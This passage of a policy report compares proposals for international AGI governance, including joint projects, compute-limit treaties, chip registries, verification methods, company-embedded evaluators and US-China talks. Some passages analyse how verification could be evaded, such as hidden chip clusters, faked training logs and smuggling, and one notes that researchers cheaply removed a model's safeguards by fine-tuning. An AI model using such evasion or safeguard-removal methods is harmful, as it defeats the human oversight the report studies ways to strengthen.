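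### Who would own the models and who would vote

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the plan closest to the Atomic Development Authority. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work. A consortium of states would run the only facility in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of compute, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Member states would outlaw larger training runs everywhere else, order cloud companies to block them, and restrict AI chip sales to non-members. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, would remain legal. All members would share the benefits, but only selected scientists would see the most sensitive research.

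Hausenloy and colleagues gave no voting rule and set political feasibility aside, so they did not address the Soviet complaint of 1946 about who would control the agency. They also cited the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that a large project can keep its secrets, but that project failed to keep its secrets from Soviet spies, though it did keep them from the public. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that key ideas in AI would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos.

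*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a smaller coalition under American leadership. It is modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would own the models but pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build them. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside it, and the training would be checked to ensure that the model was not learning to automate AI research. Other countries that kept to the limit would receive a share of the profits and access to the models, while those that did not would lose all trade in AI.

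Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that kept to the limit, and other states, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone, but major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

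The founders' rule is a more important check than it first appears, because companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, and only voting shares counted, the American share of the vote would rise to 52 out of 77, or about 68 per cent, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. Four of the nine founders could still block a decision under the founders' rule, but Forethought's draft treaty omits that rule.

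Forethought argues that an international project can bring most of its benefits even if members other than the United States influence only a few decisions. Limiting their influence in this way may be necessary to get American consent. However, China could join only by buying shares in a body with an American majority, which is the position Gromyko refused to accept for the Soviet Union. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* does not claim that a joint project is the right approach.

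A third group of plans proposes joint development without a monopoly. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European laboratory named after the particle physics centre near Geneva, costing €30–35 billion over its first three years. It would publish its less dangerous models, license riskier ones to approved firms, and let customers use the riskiest only through its own computers. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) similarly urges middle powers to pool their chips and talent, since the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Such laboratories might find safer methods, but they would add a competitor to the race instead of ending it.

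| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the models | The consortium | The project | The laboratory, which may publish or license them |
| Where the compute is | One secure site, or fewer than ten linked laboratories | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | A central site and hubs across Europe |
| Who votes | Not specified | States, in proportion to investment | One representative per member state, with votes partly weighted by investment |
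| Rival projects | Illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP | Need approval above 10²⁷ FLOP | Legal |

### A treaty of verified limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would leave chips and models with their present owners. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing models.

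An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Neither could outvote the other, so China would avoid the problem the Soviet Union faced in 1946. No other country would have a vote at first.

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model published in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as this limit would allow. They would also restrict research, since better algorithms can improve a model without more compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking such restrictions, but inspectors looking for a forbidden idea would face much the same difficulty as in biology and would depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers.

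Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is a thousand times higher, and the difference largely determines what inspectors would have to find. The table assumes that an H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its rated speed.

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |
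| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 7.6 months |

Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A hidden centre just below that size would need more than six years to exceed Forethought's limit, but only two or three days to exceed the treaty's lower limit. Satellite images could therefore help considerably in verifying Forethought's limit but rather little in verifying the treaty's.

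### What inspectors could establish today

A chip registry would record who owns each chip and where it is. It should work well for new chips because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The consultants of 1946 hoped that uranium would be as easy to control, but it proved harder.

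Chips already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It could identify the owners of 15.7 million, but had located the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the total. It had looked only for large sites, using public information, so governments could do better. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

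Smuggling widens the gap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case in which one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At 2025 prices, that is roughly 5,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) in under five days.

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they must work out what it is doing. A power meter shows that the chips are busy, but not whether they are training an AI model or simulating the climate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

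A complete shutdown of AI chips is easier to verify than a limit on their use, because inspectors can be much surer that chips are idle than that running chips comply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of chips stacked on a table instead of in server racks. However, a shutdown would also stop every use that a limit would permit.

The simplest check on declared training runs is a log of which models a centre has trained and how much compute each took, but an operator could probably fake it. A stronger version would record the data, the settings and regular copies of the weights, so that inspectors could repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the run on a computer they trusted and compare the results. They would then add up all the declared work and check whether it accounted for the chips' full capacity.

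That last step brings back the problem of material unaccounted for. Suppose a centre has 100,000 H100s and inspectors can account for its work to within 1 per cent. The unexplained 1 per cent equals the work of 1,000 chips, enough to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, accept that small uses could go undetected within such margins of error, and mainly consider activities that need thousands of chips for months.

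Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. These could start with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Until engineers have done much more work on the technical layers, a determined state could probably get round them.

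A meter inside the chip would help most. In one design, the chip carries an allowance that falls with each calculation and must be renewed under a licence. Ansari found no working prototype. Leading chip firms might need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and another four years to put enough of them into use. The European Union imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but relies on developers to report their own figures.

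Even perfect measurement would show only that a developer had obeyed the compute limit. Baker and colleagues leave to others the question of whether a model trained within that limit is safe.

### The tests of 1946

The 1946 consultants wanted a rule under which the mere existence of an activity would be a violation. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues comes closest to this. Keeping seventeen H100 chips in an unregistered basement would violate it, whatever the owner used them for. The joint projects prohibit a training run, which can take place in a data centre that also does permitted work, so an inspector would see nothing wrong. In 1946 the monopoly was expected to give a clear signal of a violation, but for AI the inspection treaty gives a clearer one because it restricts the chips themselves.

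To achieve this, the treaty needs a very broad rule. A company or university with half a million dollars of equipment would have to move it or admit inspectors. Most honest owners would presumably comply, after which an unregistered cluster would be good evidence of cheating. Until then, it could just as easily mean that the owner did not know about the rule.

Both approaches would have to lower their compute limits as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, Forethought's limit would have to fall from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over six years to cover the same models, and sooner if AI systems speed up the research. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower their limit over time. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that experts run a broad set of tests and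 adjust the limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. They admit that nobody has settled which tests to use.

A lower limit also means more places to search. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the limit falls, inspectors would first lose the ability to find hidden clusters. Inspectors could still monitor known chips and track new ones, at a rising cost. This analysis covers only technical feasibility, not how governments would react to the inspections. Scher and colleagues include research restrictions in their treaty because these could slow the limit's fall, although they are the hardest part of the treaty to check.

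Forethought's proposal adapts the strategic balance of 1946, which was meant to make seizing a plant pointless. It would divide the data centres between the United States and the other founders, and give the leaders of every founding state a switch to turn them off. It would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

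Copying weakens this protection. Everyone would know if a government seized an enrichment plant, but the owner of a model may not notice that someone has copied its weights, because the original stays in place. The encryption protects weights in storage, but the chips have to use them whenever the model runs, and half of those chips would be on American soil. If the United States captured a usable copy, the other founders would have only fragments. Giving each of them a complete copy would restore the balance, but thieves would then have nine places to target.

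Spreading the data centres would still help somewhat, because a thief needs many chips to run a leading model at scale or train its successor. It would not help with models that developers have already published. Gomes notes that people can download these models, alter them and run smaller versions on ordinary computers. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. This takes too little compute for either kind of agreement to detect.

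Gomes concludes that restricting published models would mostly lead their users to hide, and prefers safeguards built into chips, along with an international body loosely resembling the IAEA. The argument is stronger for models that are already public than for unreleased ones, because keeping a dangerous new model's weights secret at least delays its spread.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

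Zaidi and Dafoe listed seven ways in which AI differs from early nuclear technology. Some of these have changed since 2021.

| Difference in 2021 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Private companies lead in AI, while states controlled nuclear technology | Still true, though governments now restrict exports of chips |
| AI knowledge is widely held and public | Less true of the leading companies, which guard their weights and methods |
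| AI is already in wide economic use, and the barriers to entry are lower | More true of using and adapting models, less true of training the largest |
| The dangers of AI are harder to see | Somewhat less true, since governments now discuss AI incidents |
| Accidents with AI are probably harder to prevent | Still true |
| AI is harder to verify | Less true of very large training runs, still true of small models |
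| AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau | Still true |

The last difference may matter most for an agreement. A state that can strike back after a nuclear attack can accept a limit on bombs because it gains little from more of them, whereas a state with good AI may still expect to gain a great deal from better AI. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that an AI agreement has no similar basis yet. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom she also reviews, think the threat of states attacking each other's AI infrastructure could provide one. If so, a registry of chips would also show states where to attack, making the transparency trade-off much worse.

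Zaidi and Dafoe also compared the politics of the two periods. Nuclear technology arrived at the end of a terrible war, and the whole world had seen what it did to Hiroshima. AI has caused no comparable shock. But they thought today's great powers knew more about each other and were in much less direct conflict than the United States and the Soviet Union had been. The second point looks weaker now. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and both governments treat AI as a contest.

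Critics of the nuclear comparison say that AI is a general-purpose technology, largely software, and mostly in private hands. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that use the comparison, argues that it can help even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, warns of mistakes, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are fair reasons to study the history, but they are less help to someone designing a treaty, who needs to know whether a particular method would work on chips as well as it did on uranium. For that purpose, the comparison holds fairly well for large data centres and badly for published weights.

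### Evaluators inside the companies

Two American companies have given outside evaluators access without any treaty. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, now had access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic can remove limited passages from their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

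These evaluators are the equivalent of the resident inspectors in the 1946 debate, whom the Soviet Union refused to accept. They may learn much that a visitor would miss. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, they are there because the companies invited them. They cannot license or stop a training run, and they do not report to a foreign government. The arrangement is useful practice for inspection, but it has not yet been tested by a case in which an evaluator finds something the company badly wants to hide.

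### The talks between the United States and China

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. They discussed AI at the first meeting, in Beijing in May, but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). According to Roytburg (2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), officials had held a first dialogue on AI by the second meeting, at the White House in September. The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November.

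| Meeting | In official accounts | In remarks only |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | China: the two sides can continue the dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of AI. United States: a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Trump: he would leave AI regulation as it is |
| Shenzhen, November | China: the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | Trump: some joint guardrails are needed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: humans must take part in military decisions made with AI |

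*‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) gives the Chinese account of the September talks. ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to set up the channel for incidents. But Mills (*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026) described only an agreement to discuss one, and quoted the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*, 2026).

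The November meeting produced stronger wording but little detail. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails". Trump did not explain what they would be, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. Voice of America found no mention of Bessent's point about military decisions in any written statement released after the talks.

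A channel for reporting incidents would be a form of declaration. Each government would decide what to report, and neither would admit inspectors or accept a limit on training. The channel could still help in a crisis, when one government needs to know whether the other intended an attack or lost control of its own software.

BigGo Finance also reported that the United States tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip sales to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Export controls and a chip registry both depend on knowing where the chips are, but a country that export controls force to buy chips secretly has a strong reason to stay out of a registry. Baker and colleagues suggested that broad export bans might be unnecessary if inspectors could verify how buyers used their chips. China would then have something to gain from inspection, but the United States would first have to trust verification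 methods that engineers have not finished building.
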